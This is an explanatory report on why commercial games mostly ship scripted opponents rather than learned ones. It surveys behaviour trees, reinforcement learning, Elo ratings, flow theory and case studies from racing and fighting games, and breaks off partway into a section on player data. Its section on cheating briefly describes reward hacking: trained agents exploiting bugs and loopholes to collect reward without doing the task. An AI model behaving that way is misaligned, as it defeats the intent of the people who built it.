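# Why commercial video games rarely use learned opponents, and what this means for research on AI exploits

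## What does a computer opponent do, and how is one usually built?

A computer opponent is a character, vehicle or whole army in a video game that a program controls and a player competes against. Examples include the ghosts in *Pac-Man*, the soldiers in a shooter, the rival drivers in a racing game and the goalkeeper in a football game. Many times a minute, the program reads the state of the game and picks what its character does next, such as walking to a doorway or firing a shot. Developers call these programs "game AI", although much of the code is ordinary and written by hand.

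Developers can produce those choices in two ways. They can write the decision rules themselves, which makes the opponent scripted, however elaborate the rules are. Or they can build a learned opponent by training a model to make the decisions, using its own play or recordings of people playing. Learned opponents have beaten human champions at several games, but commercial studios still mostly ship scripted ones, for reasons that have as much to do with the purpose of an opponent as with what the technology can do.

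### Stand-ins and designed enemies

Computer opponents serve different purposes. In *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who build game characters at large studios, independent studios and industrial research labs, and they distinguish bots from non-player characters. A bot fills a role that a human could have played, such as the other side in a strategy match, and designers want it to act roughly as a human player would. A non-player character, or NPC, has a part in a designed experience. For example, the alien that stalks the player in the horror game *Alien: Isolation* is there to frighten them. One designer said that an enemy's role was to die without breaking the player's immersion, which requires the player to be able to anticipate its moves.

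The difference affects how developers make an opponent easier. An enemy in a shooter's story campaign can fire slow projectiles that the player can dodge. Slow bullets from a bot in a multiplayer match would look absurd, because the bot is standing in for a person with the same gun as everyone else, so developers add random error to its aim instead. Players expect fair play and human-like skill from a bot but much less so from a designed enemy, so they will accept a dragon with fifty times their own health.

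Yannakakis and Togelius (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Games*, draw a grid along similar lines. One axis separates playing in the player's role from playing in some other role, and the other separates playing to win from playing for the experience. AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the systems that mastered Go and the strategy game *StarCraft II*, take the player's role and play to win. Enemy NPCs take another role and play for the experience. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, goes further and says that all game AI has a single purpose, which is to help developers create a compelling experience. This is a practitioner's belief more than a finding, and it fits a horror monster better than a chess program, but it explains why a stronger opponent does not automatically count as a better one.

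### Four ways to write the rules

The studio developers whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed commonly used four techniques.

A finite state machine is a set of states, each with its own actions, plus conditions that move the character from one state to another. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Electronic Arts, describes how the company's game *EA SPORTS FC 25* uses one for its goalkeeper. The goalkeeper switches from a positioning state to a saving state when a shot is coming, and the positioning state contains another state machine. State machines need little computation and are easy to understand while they are small. But a machine with n states can have up to n(n − 1) transitions, or 90 for ten states, and developers have to write and maintain the ones the game needs.

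A behaviour tree replaces that web with a hierarchy. The leaves test conditions or carry out actions, and the branches above them determine which leaf runs. The two main kinds of branch are selectors and sequences. A selector tries its children in order until one succeeds or is under way, while a sequence runs its children in order until one fails. The tree in the 2004 shooter *Halo 2* held about 50 behaviours, according to *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005). Most of its branches ran the first behaviour they could from a prioritised list, and a higher-priority behaviour could interrupt it at the next update.

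In a utility system, a formula scores every available action, and the character either takes the highest-scoring one or picks at random, with the odds weighted by score. For a badly wounded soldier, "take cover" might score 0.8 and "attack" 0.5. *The Sims* scores actions by combining how hungry or tired a character is with what each nearby object offers. Priorities shift smoothly with the situation, but developers have many numbers to tune. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues that changing one set of inputs without a matching change elsewhere quickly led to "dangerous behaviour accidentally".

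With a planner, developers give each character goals and a list of actions, along with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes to the world. During play, a search program chains these actions into a plan that meets a goal. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes how this worked in the shooter *F.E.A.R.* Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walked its rounds and opened fire when it saw the player. The assassin ran cloaked through the warehouse, clung to a wall, then jumped down to attack with its fists. The rat had no attack actions, so the search found no plan to kill the enemy and the rat kept patrolling.

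Developers wrote each action the assassin took and the conditions for using it, though not the exact sequence. For the purposes of this report, an opponent that uses a planner is therefore still scripted. Studios also combine the techniques. Soldiers in *Battlefield 6*, another Electronic Arts game, use both a behaviour tree and a planner.

### One guard, built twice

A guard in a game might patrol a yard, chase the player on sight and give up after 30 seconds without seeing the player. The give-up rule comes from *Why Video Game AI does not Use Machine Learning*, by Skarupke, a former game AI programmer. Skarupke points out that the rule makes sense only in a game, because a real guard would raise the alarm.

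As a state machine, the guard needs two states and a timer.

| State | What the guard does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Walks to the next patrol point | The player comes into view: set the timer to zero and switch to Chase |
| Chase | Runs to where the player last appeared | The timer counts up while the player is out of view and returns to zero on each new sighting; at 30 seconds, switch to Patrol |

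Suppose the player steps into view 10 seconds into the level, ducks behind a wall at 15 seconds, briefly shows an elbow at 40 seconds and then stays hidden. The guard starts chasing at 10 seconds. The timer has reached 25 seconds when the elbow appears, and the sighting resets it to zero. The guard gives up at 70 seconds.

The same guard as a behaviour tree looks like this:

```
Selector (take the first branch that works)
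  1. Sequence: chase
       Condition: last sighting less than 30 seconds ago?
       Action:    run to the player's last known position
       Action:    look around
  2. Sequence: patrol
       Action:    walk to the next patrol point
       Action:    wait a moment
```

The game runs through this tree from the top at regular intervals. *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit* (Champandard and Dunstan) gives five times a second as a common rate. For the first 10 seconds the condition fails, so the chase sequence fails and the selector moves on to the patrol. Then the player appears, the condition holds, and the chase takes over. At 70 seconds the condition fails again and the patrol resumes. The selector has to recheck its first branch at every update, because otherwise the guard would finish walking to the next patrol point before reacting to the player.

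The two guards look the same to a player, but adding a third behaviour takes different work in each design. Champandard and Dunstan build a robot guard that shoots or closes in when the player is visible, searches the last known position when the player has just vanished, and otherwise wanders. In the tree, the developer adds searching as one more branch at the right place in the order. In the state machine, searching is a new state, and the developer has to decide how the guard enters it from, and leaves it for, each of the other states.

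Beginners build something close to this example. Epic Games' *Behavior Tree Quick Start Guide*, the official tutorial for the widely used Unreal Engine, explains how to build an enemy with a chase branch, a patrol branch and a timer that ends the pursuit 4 seconds after the enemy loses sight of the player. A developer can get the 30-second guard by changing the 4 to 30.

### How a learned opponent differs

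A learned opponent has a policy instead of a box to type in. A policy is a trained function that takes in an observation (what the opponent can currently detect) and returns an action. The function is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights adjusted during training.

In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*, for example, Liu, Cann and colleagues (2025) from the chip maker AMD trained separate policies for skills such as fighting, fleeing and hiding, and used a hand-built tree to choose among them. The observations come from 36 rays that detect the target, obstacles and ammunition points, and from the character's health, ammunition count and direction to its target. The actions include moving and, for the fighting policy, shooting.

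Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For the fighting skill, they set the reward at 0.1 for hitting the player and 1.0 for killing the player, and deducted 0.001 at every step to discourage delay. An opponent that lands nine hits and then kills the player on the 200th step collects roughly 0.9 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.7.

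Formally, reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The E stands for the expected value, an average over all the ways the game might unfold when the opponent follows that policy, since players and dice behave differently each time. In words: find the way of playing that collects the most reward on average, with sooner rewards counting for more than later ones. Fun appears nowhere in the expression unless somebody finds a way to put it into r.

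In a competitive game, the learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself, often including older copies, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play requires no human opponents or examples of human play, and it can train a policy to play well beyond human skill. It can also leave the policy unprepared for odd tactics that none of its copies tried.

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of human play. The recordings pair each situation with the action the player chose, and the policy learns to produce that action. Yannakakis and Togelius call the basic version behaviour cloning. It suits a bot that is meant to play like a human, including making human mistakes, but a studio rarely has enough recordings before its game is released. Imitation learning also combines well with reinforcement learning. AlphaStar began by imitating human matches, then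 improved through reinforcement learning against other versions of itself.

The guard could learn to give up after 30 seconds if the reward penalised longer pursuits and the policy could observe the time since the last sighting. Skarupke's claim that no learning algorithm would ever arrive at this behaviour is therefore too strong. But the designer would have put the rule into the reward, and would still have to train the guard and check that it had learned the rule as intended.

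Training can stop at release or continue afterward. A frozen policy keeps the weights it had when the game shipped. The opponent still reacts to the player, because new observations lead to new actions, but a trick that reliably beats it will keep working. A policy that keeps learning changes its weights in response to matches with customers. It might learn to counter the trick, but it might also learn something worse. Skarupke warns that players could deliberately feed it nonsense. Continued learning also creates a problem for testers, because the opponent they approved is no longer quite the one that players meet. A studio can also retrain the policy itself and release the new version as an update, keeping the weights fixed between updates. Sestini and colleagues report that they can correct a weakness in a learned goalkeeper this way with 2 to 4 hours of extra training.

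### What an Elo rating measures

Researchers often report an agent's strength as an Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. The rating predicts results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win counting as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger when the result was a surprise.

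Only the difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful, and only if the players have met directly or are linked by a chain of shared opponents. A rating of 2,000 in one game can't be compared with a rating in another. A high rating also doesn't rule out a glaring weakness that no one in the player pool has found yet. Most importantly, Elo measures how often an opponent wins, which is nearly irrelevant for a guard in a stealth game.

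### Three meanings of cheating

People use the word "cheating" for three different things in games, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Developers may give the opponent an advantage that the player lacks, such as extra money or information about what lies behind a wall. In the strategy game *Kohan 2*, which Dill worked on, the computer side had a chance every 30 seconds or so to explore a spot where the program's data already showed something worth finding. The developers chose this advantage, so the opponent is working as intended when it uses it.

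An opponent may also find an exploit, a way of gaining score or advantage that the designers did not intend. This happens mainly with learned opponents, because training rewards whatever works, including the use of bugs and loopholes. A designer who used reinforcement learning told Jacob and colleagues that suspiciously high rewards could be a sign of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task.

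Some people cheat with software, such as a program that aims the gun in an online shooter or a bot that plays whole matches for them. The software may work just as its maker intended, and the wrong is that one person is deceiving others. This kind of cheating has nothing to do with whether a studio's own opponents are scripted or learned.

### Champions in the laboratory, scripts in the shops

In 2016 AlphaGo, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players. In 2019 OpenAI's agents defeated the reigning world champions at *Dota 2*, a team battle game, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of *StarCraft II*. In October 2021 Sony's GT Sophy outraced champion drivers of *Gran Turismo*. *Dota 2*, *StarCraft II* and *Gran Turismo* are commercial video games, and the agents playing them had to handle hidden information, real-time control, or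 both.

Most opponents in commercial games are still scripted. Dill wrote in 2013 that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI. More than a decade later, Liu and colleagues described the adoption of reinforcement learning in commercial games as slow, and *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) called behaviour trees a predominant paradigm in modern game development. These are expert judgements, not based on counts of released games, but they agree with each other, and the goalkeeper and soldiers at Electronic Arts are consistent with them.

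Commercial games may rarely use learned opponents partly because training them is difficult. Skarupke lists this reason first, and small learned opponents do not always outperform hand-written ones. In the arena that Liu and colleagues built, a purely hand-written tree won 59% of matches against an aggressive test opponent, compared with 53% for the tree with learned skills and 41% for a single learned policy. But difficulty cannot be the only reason, because Sestini and colleagues, who train such agents for a living, say that superhuman performance is relatively easy to reach and that it is much harder to train an opponent to behave as the game's designers want.

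## Which commercial games have used learned opponents?

Testing the claim that studios mostly ship scripted opponents would require recording how each game released in a given year controls its enemies. This would be hard because most studios keep the workings of their games private, and a player can't see whether a small neural network is making an opponent's choices. The claim therefore rests on what developers say about their own industry.

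Developers' statements from the mid-2010s support this. In 2015, the trade publication Game Developer surveyed AI programmers, one of whom reported mostly using techniques that were well known in the 1970s. At about the same time, *Street Fighter IV* producer Yoshinori Ono admitted in GamesRadar's *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?* that the basics of fighting-game AI had changed little since *Street Fighter II* (1991).

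Machine learning helps to sell games, so studios that use it have a reason to say so, and it seems unlikely that many games have learned opponents that were never announced. But studios also have a reason to exaggerate. In *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3* (2025), Embark Studios credited machine learning with simulating "real intelligence and tactical thinking" in the game's robots. The studio's design director, Virgil Watkins, said in PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* that the technique only taught the robots to walk and find their way around. When publicity conflicts with a developer's description of how the system works, the developer's description is more reliable.

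The exceptions below differ mainly in how much of the character's behaviour was learned. Developers trained only body movement in some games, a single tactical decision in others, and more or less all of the character's play in a third group. The table also includes two games with learning pets, which are not really opponents, because these games are the usual examples of machine learning in games.

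| Game | What training produced | Did learning continue after release? |
|---|---|---|
| **Body movement** | | |
| *Source of Madness* (2022) | How newly generated monsters go after the player | Unclear |
| *ARC Raiders* (2025) | How legged robots walk and get past obstacles | Only through retraining by the studio |
| **One tactical decision** | | |
| *Supreme Commander 2* (2010) | How a platoon responds to the enemies it meets | No |
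| **Most or all of play** | | |
| *Creatures* (1996), *Black & White* (2001) | What a pet chooses to do | Yes, during play |
| *Colin McRae Rally 2.0* (2000) | Driving along the track | No |
| *Forza* games from 2005 | The driving style of real players | Yes, from players' driving |
| *Forza Motorsport* (2023) | Fast racing lines | Only through retraining by the studio |
| *MotoGP 23* (2023) | Riding and overtaking | Unclear |
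| *Killer Instinct* shadows | One player's fighting habits | Yes, from new matches |
| *Tekken 8* ghosts (2024) | One player's fighting habits | Yes, from new matches |
| *Street Fighter 6* V-Rivals (2024) | How players of a chosen rank fight | Capcom has added new rivals |

This list is surely incomplete. But thousands of games come out every year, so even if it left out ten learned opponents for each one it includes, scripted opponents would still be far more common.

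### Learned legs, scripted decisions

In *ARC Raiders*, released in 2025, players scavenge in a world patrolled by hostile robots. Watkins told PC Gamer that Embark's designers and engineers had written by hand all the behaviour that convinced some players, soon after release, that the robots were studying them. Those players described robots that searched popular hiding places and found better angles to shoot from.

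Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine learning research at Embark, explained in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* why the studio used reinforcement learning for its legged robots. In most games, a walking enemy plays a stored animation, and bumping into it has no effect. Embark wanted its robots to be physical objects that a blast could knock into a wall or off their path, so they had to keep their own balance. Conventional control methods were enough for flying drones, but reinforcement learning was the only method the team found that worked for machines with legs.

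A trained policy therefore controls where a robot places its feet, while behaviour trees and utility scoring handle the higher-level decisions. If a box is in the way, the behaviour tree tells the robot to go forward, and the policy determines whether it climbs over the box or walks around it. The policy makes some small choices about route, but it does not choose whom to attack or how.

Even this limited use of learning took five to ten people years of work, and Embark almost cut the system several times because the movement didn't look good enough. The team kept it because of a method called adversarial motion priors. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's movements from reference animation, and the policy earns reward for movements that the second network can't distinguish from the animation.

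Embark also improved how the robots sense their surroundings. An early version of the perception system measured the height of the ground on a grid seen from above, which worked in the open but failed under a roof. After the improvement, the robots could suddenly get around inside buildings. In the conference programme for the talk *Learning to Move*, Singh-Blom (2026) described the perception system as built on point clouds, which are sets of points marking the surfaces around a robot.

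The robots do not learn from players during play. Singh-Blom agreed that they can seem to develop new tactics over time, but he attributed this to the staff, who notice behaviour they like, perhaps in a YouTube video, and build training scenarios that encourage more of it. They vary the placement of objects in those scenarios so that the behaviour persists when the level changes.

*Source of Madness*, an action game, generates new monsters in the style of H. P. Lovecraft for every match. Its developers used reinforcement learning to teach the monsters how to target the player. Animators can't prepare a walk for a creature that doesn't exist until the match begins, so here too training did something that hand-written methods could not.

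### One decision in a strategy game

The opponent in the strategy game *Supreme Commander 2* uses four small neural networks, one each for land, naval, bomber and fighter platoons. When a platoon meets enemy units, its network selects a response, such as attacking a certain kind of target or retreating. The developers trained the networks before release and then froze them. Ordinary scripts control the rest of the opponent's play, including its economy and construction. *Planetary Annihilation*, a later strategy game, also uses neural networks in its standard opponent.

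This is a cautious use of learning, because if the network chooses badly, the computer side loses only one platoon and its larger plan stays intact. Weighing up a mixed force of units also suits a network, because it involves many numbers and few clear rules.

### Pets and companions

In *Creatures* and *Black & White*, animals continue to learn during play on the customer's own computer. In *Creatures*, players raise small animals called norns, whose neural networks change as the player tickles them for good behaviour and slaps them for bad. In *Black & White*, the player is a god with a giant animal that learns what to eat, whom to help and what to destroy, partly from being stroked or slapped. Its developers combined several learning techniques with a hand-designed model of the animal's beliefs and desires.

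Both games built their play around the usual risks of continued learning. When a norn learns something foolish, the player gets to correct it, but an enemy soldier that did the same would just look broken. This may be why neither game, despite the attention it received, led to many others with enemies that learn during play.

Characters driven by language models have also appeared mostly as companions so far. At a trade show in January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean publisher Krafton presented Smart Zoi and PUBG Ally. Smart Zoi is a feature of the life simulation *inZOI* in which a small language model plans a character's day and reflects on it afterwards. Krafton included it as an experimental option when *inZOI* went on sale in unfinished form that March. PUBG Ally was a demonstration of a teammate for the shooter *PUBG* that talks with the player, shares equipment and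 fights alongside them. Nvidia also announced an opponent, a boss monster in Wemade's online game *MIR5* that was meant to adjust its tactics based on players' earlier fights. An announcement is much weaker evidence than a released game, and the only clear release among these examples, Smart Zoi, does not involve an opponent.

Research partnerships are also uncertain evidence that commercial games use learned opponents. Google DeepMind (2026) described a major new partnership with Fenris Creations, built around the space game *EVE Online*. The game serves as a setting for AI research, but players have not received a new opponent from the partnership.

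### Racing: from copying drivers to finding the fastest line

Racing games have used learned opponents the longest. *Colin McRae Rally 2.0* (2000) used a neural network, trained before release, to drive the computer's cars. Microsoft introduced the better-known Drivatar, short for "driving avatar", with the first *Forza Motorsport* in 2005.

Drivatars began as imitation learning. According to Xbox Wire's article on *Forza Horizon 2*, Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge designed a system that took data from human drivers, applied it to the course, and passed the result through a virtual controller into the game's normal physics. A Drivatar therefore drove a new lap in a person's style rather than replaying a recorded one. Starting with *Forza Motorsport 5* in 2013, the learning moved to Microsoft's servers, which gathered data from every player with a connected console, and players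 began to race against their friends' Drivatars. In *Forza Horizon 2*, where players can drive across open country, the system gave more weight to a player's aggression and willingness to take shortcuts. The Drivatars began to find their own cross-country shortcuts, which the developers had not expected but considered a benefit.

Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI* (2023) reports that Drivatars, which copied players' driving, also reproduced the habits of unsafe drivers, and races could turn into something like a demolition derby. For the 2023 *Forza Motorsport*, the developer Turn 10 stopped copying players' driving, so a friend's Drivatar now brings only the friend's paintwork and other customisation. Turn 10 instead used machine learning across every combination of track, car and weather to make the cars fast without hidden help. The previous game had three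 driving lines, which developers added by hand, and the new one has nineteen for each combination. In a comparison on one track, the new opponent was 13 seconds faster than the old one.

*Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (Turn 10 Studios, 2025) explains that the studio ran thousands of simulated laps for each track layout and type of car to build a custom racing line. In traffic, the computer-driven cars often had to leave that line, and then they collided or slid off the road. The update trained them on several lines so they could switch between them while racing side by side. On this account, the cars mostly learned where to drive, which is a narrower use of learning than having a network decide every movement of the wheel.

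It is less clear what the Drivatars in *Forza Horizon 6* (2026) learn from. Gizchina's *Forza Horizon 6 Has a Villain*, an article about a notoriously aggressive Drivatar named Bowie Knife99, describes them as trained on real players' data. An unsigned summary, Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System*, instead describes them as independent agents that borrow only players' names and paintwork. The second account fits Turn 10's 2023 change better, but a different studio, Playground Games, makes the *Horizon* games, and neither article is conclusive. The studio's own notices deal only with difficulty. Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) reported that within days of release players complained that the Drivatars were too fast and aggressive at higher settings. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026)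 list changes to the balance in June.

The Italian studio Milestone relies more on training. Top Gear Singapore's *AI might doom us, but it’s making racing games better* describes how the riders in *MotoGP 23* are given information and objectives and learn for themselves how to lap and overtake. A motorcycle is harder to control than a car because it has two separate brakes, a lean angle to manage and a front wheel that can lift when leaving a corner. The riders take slightly different lines and sometimes make unscripted mistakes. In a 2025 text reposted by a TechPowerUp forum member, Milestone called the same technology one of the most challenging parts of its off-road game *Monster Energy Supercross 25*.

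*Gran Turismo 7* also offers races against Sony's GT Sophy. With three leading series using learned opponents, PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff* described an AI revolution in racing games. Learned opponents are still rare across the industry as a whole, but no longer in realistic racing games.

### Fighting games: an opponent made from a player

Learned opponents in fighting games have mostly imitated human players. *Virtua Fighter 4* and *Super Smash Bros. for Wii U* let players train a computer fighter, though GamesRadar thought neither did it very well.

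The "shadows" in *Killer Instinct* reproduce one player's habits and were meant to be recognisable as that player. Each player has a separate shadow for each character they use, with separate data for each type of opponent. Bruce Hayles, an engineer at the developer Iron Galaxy, explained that a shadow does only things its owner has done, so if the owner never blocks in training, the shadow never blocks either. New matches keep updating the shadow, so if its owner drops a habit after being punished for it, the shadow drops it too. Owners can also send their shadows online to fight other people.

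The technique is case-based reasoning, which stores past situations along with what the player did in them, then looks for the most similar one when a new situation comes up. It still needs a lot of human design. JikGuard's *The Killer Groove* describes how the system records everything in a match and then groups the low-level actions into patterns such as traps, combos and counters, typically 400 to 700 of them. Derek Neal, a former tournament player on the development team, helped decide how the game should recognise these patterns. Neal and Hayles later presented the system to other developers as a case study in *Designing AI for Competitive Games* (2016).

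*Tekken 8* brought the idea back in January 2024. Its publisher, Bandai Namco, advertises "ghosts" on its page *TEKKEN 8* that mimic a player's style and quirks and become more accurate the more that player fights. The game's director, Kohei Ikeda, said in Ellison's *the minds behind Tekken 8 reveal how they made a masterpiece* that the ghosts grew out of one engineer's separate research. He said earlier systems had failed to move as the team imagined even after hundreds or thousands of matches, but this one picked up a playing style immediately. Neither source explains how the ghosts learn, and Ikeda was promoting his game when he made the claim about speed.

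Capcom's version, V-Rival in *Street Fighter 6*, imitates groups of players. In GamingBolt's *Street Fighter 6 Trailer Outlines V-Rival and its Customizable AI Opponents* (2024), Capcom said it built these opponents by analysing "countless online battles" from ranked play. The player chooses a character, rank and control scheme, and fights something like a typical player of that description. Gamer Matters' *Street Fighter 6 Will Let You Fight Against AI Bots* puts the number of contributing players in the millions and notes that they can consent to Capcom's use of their data. Ono had spoken of finding a use for match data on that scale about nine years earlier. Gundroog reported in *Woshige Appears As A Special V-Rival In Street Fighter 6* that Capcom has since added a V-Rival modelled on one professional, Ryuichi "Woshige" Shigeno.

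*Street Fighter 6* still has an ordinary computer opponent, however. Automaton's *Street Fighter 6's CPU is designed to feel "pressured"* covers a talk in which a Capcom planner explained how the team designed that opponent by hand to seem pressured and make input mistakes. The V-Rivals are a separate mode that suits practice. So even a game with a learned opponent may use a scripted one for most of its single-player content.

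Reinforcement learning is less common in released fighting games, though Tencent's *Naruto Mobile* uses it for an opponent called Shūkai. A demonstration by the Korean company NCSOFT shows that the method can produce strong enough opponents. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho et al., 2019) describes agents trained for duels in the online game *Blade & Soul*. Different rewards produced aggressive, defensive and balanced versions. The aggressive one received a larger penalty for each moment that passed and for keeping its distance. The three trained against one another for two weeks, the equivalent of four years of play. At a live event in 2018, the agents won three of seven matches against professionals, and the aggressive version was undefeated. Their overall win rate against five professionals was 62%.

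### Why these two genres?

Racing and fighting games share several features that make training easier, including short contests. A *Blade & Soul* duel averages two minutes, or 1,200 decisions at ten per second. Oh and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.995, so at the start of an average duel a win counts for only about 0.2% of its full value. This is one reason to add a smaller reward whenever the gap in health changes. A half-hour strategy match at the same pace would involve 18,000 decisions, and it would be far harder to determine which of them affected the result.

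The rules are also the same for both sides. Each driver tries to finish first and each fighter tries to empty the other's health bar, so the result of the contest can be used as the reward, whereas a guard in a stealth game has no such measure.

The computer can also use the same controls as a person. The first Drivatars drove through a virtual controller, and players in a fighting game act entirely through a short list of button presses. Every match between humans is therefore already a training example in the format the policy needs. Sharing controls also lets the opponent stand in for a human player. Hayles contrasted fighting "what the developer wants you to fight" with the unpredictability of a live opponent, and a shadow is meant to provide that unpredictability.

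Multiplayer shooters also have symmetrical rules and shared controls, but they have not adopted learned opponents to the same degree, so these features are only part of the explanation. In a race or a duel, nearly everything that matters is visible. Shooters add teammates, enemies hidden behind walls and large maps that change with updates, which give a policy more to learn and more ways to fail.

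Racing and fighting games also suit different kinds of training. Lap time is a clear measure to improve, and opponents trained to imitate drivers also copied their crashes, so *Forza Motorsport* moved away from imitation. Players of fighting games want to practise against other people's habits, including the bad ones, so an opponent that imitates a person is more useful for this than one that plays as well as possible.

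## Is an opponent that plays better more fun?

In a duel that can't end in a draw, a learned opponent might be trained with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the player's chance of winning is p, the opponent's expected reward is 1 − p, so the opponent can increase it only by lowering the player's chance of winning. Reinforcement learning will keep lowering that chance for as long as it can. The studio wants people to enjoy the duel and come back for another, but the reward doesn't measure whether they do either.

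Kotaku Australia quoted Trott, a Microsoft engineer, on monsters trained on cloud computers: "with enough training and enough compute, they will beat the player every time." Trott thought the challenge for developers would be to scale back the training.

How much a stronger opponent affects enjoyment depends on how enjoyment changes with p, the player's chance of winning. As an illustration, if enjoyment equals 4p(1 − p), it is zero when the result is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the two sides are even. The Elo formula converts a rating gap into a chance of winning, so the effect of a stronger opponent is easy to calculate under this assumption.

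| Opponent's rating compared with the player's | Player's chance of winning | Opponent's expected reward | Player's enjoyment (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 200 points lower | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 points higher | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 400 points higher | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 800 points higher | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

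In the table, the opponent's reward keeps rising as it improves, but the player's enjoyment rises only until the match is even and then falls sharply. Whether a studio would conclude that better play is more fun or less fun would therefore depend on whether it tested an early version or the finished champion. Enjoyment also depends on the player's skill, since a policy that gives one player an even match may be 400 points too strong for another.

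A game needn't be most fun when the player wins half the time. In a story campaign, the player can usually retry a fight until they win. Even with only a 20% chance of beating a boss on each attempt, the player has an 89% chance of beating it within ten tries, if the attempts are independent.

### Flow, and how good the evidence for it is

The idea of a peak in the middle comes largely from the theory of flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in an activity. According to the theory, people are most absorbed when a task is about as hard as they can handle. A harder task makes them anxious, and an easier one bores them. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020) describes the "flow channel" between boredom and anxiety as one of the most common models in writing on game design. Players differ in where they want to be in that channel.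 According to *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025), people who mainly want to complete a game's objectives tend to prefer a smooth experience, while those who play for enjoyment want more of a challenge.

The evidence is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, note that Csikszentmihalyi placed the best experiences near a "50/50 balance" without specifying what the numbers referred to. They knew of only five earlier studies that had compared an objective measure of difficulty, relative to each person's skill, with a separate measure of enjoyment or engagement, and the results conflicted. Online chess players enjoyed themselves most when the two sides' pieces were of about equal value, but people played an online maths game longer the easier it was. A follow-up to the maths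 study found the same pattern, except that players who had deliberately chosen their own difficulty played longest at a medium level.

Cutting and colleagues then ran an experiment with 311 people. They built a short board game in which players compete with a computer opponent to collect coins. The opponent searched ahead for moves that would lead to a chosen final margin. It aimed to lose to one group by 15 points, draw with another, and beat the third by 15. Players in the pilot typically scored about 30. The method produced the intended differences without people noticing, but the researchers detected no significant effect on enjoyment or engagement. *Struggle as Flow* (2026) cites a later test by Deterding and Cutting, who found that balance affected how balanced the game seemed to players but not how they behaved.

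A round of this game lasted two or three minutes, and none of the players had any history with it, so the experiment can't show that people would tolerate months of losing to an opponent in a game they had bought. Its result still means that the curve in the table is a useful illustration rather than an established law.

### Two games that a better enemy would spoil

In many single-player levels of *StarCraft II*, the player faces an overwhelming enemy and gradually defeats it. Skarupke explains that this works because the enemy sends attack waves at regular intervals. Each wave is a little harder than the last, and the player uses the gaps to prepare. If a capable opponent controlled the same forces, it would attack while the player was weak and win quickly. The designers could give the enemy such a large army only because they knew the enemy would hold most of it back. Skarupke thinks that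 a studio could probably make an enjoyable game around a strong *StarCraft II* agent, but that the studio would have fewer kinds of level to choose from.

A small prototype from the studio Eidos-Montréal had a related problem. *Gameplay Prediction via Machine Learning for Adaptive Game AI*, by Alexandre Peyrot and Romain Trachel, describes the prototype, a game of hide-and-seek on a flat square with 29 pillars. The player has to collect 16 items without being caught. A behaviour tree controls the enemy, which chases the player on sight and otherwise searches. Peyrot and Trachel used machine learning to choose where it searched.

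They recorded 400 games, about 2.6 hours of play, between a simple scripted enemy and an automated player. They used these games to train a small neural network to make two predictions about any spot on the map. One was how soon the enemy would catch the player if the enemy went there, and the other concerned the player's next pickup. The capture prediction worked well. Sending the enemy to the most threatening spots produced a hard mode, and sending it to the least threatening produced an easy one. Over 280 games, three testers from the studio collected an average of 6.7 items in hard mode and 12 in easy mode.

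Peyrot and Trachel also explored the pickup prediction, hoping the enemy would sometimes stop chasing the player to defend an item. In early trials, the enemy strongly favoured certain corners and guarded the items there. This led to what they called "stale gameplay", in which the player could collect every item except the last and so could never finish the level.

The network was trained to predict events, not to win, so it hadn't learned this behaviour as a winning strategy. It was still an excellent defence, because the enemy had to protect only one of the 16 items to stop the player from ever finishing. A reward for preventing the player's victory would have favoured the same behaviour. The two developers had wanted something more like *Pac-Man*, where the game is better because the ghosts hunt less effectively, alternating between chasing the player and scattering.

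### What happened when a racing game's opponents improved

Designers' accounts can't show how thousands of customers react. Two groups of researchers have studied this using records from commercial online games. Both measured how much people played, which matters a great deal to a studio but is only a rough guide to enjoyment.

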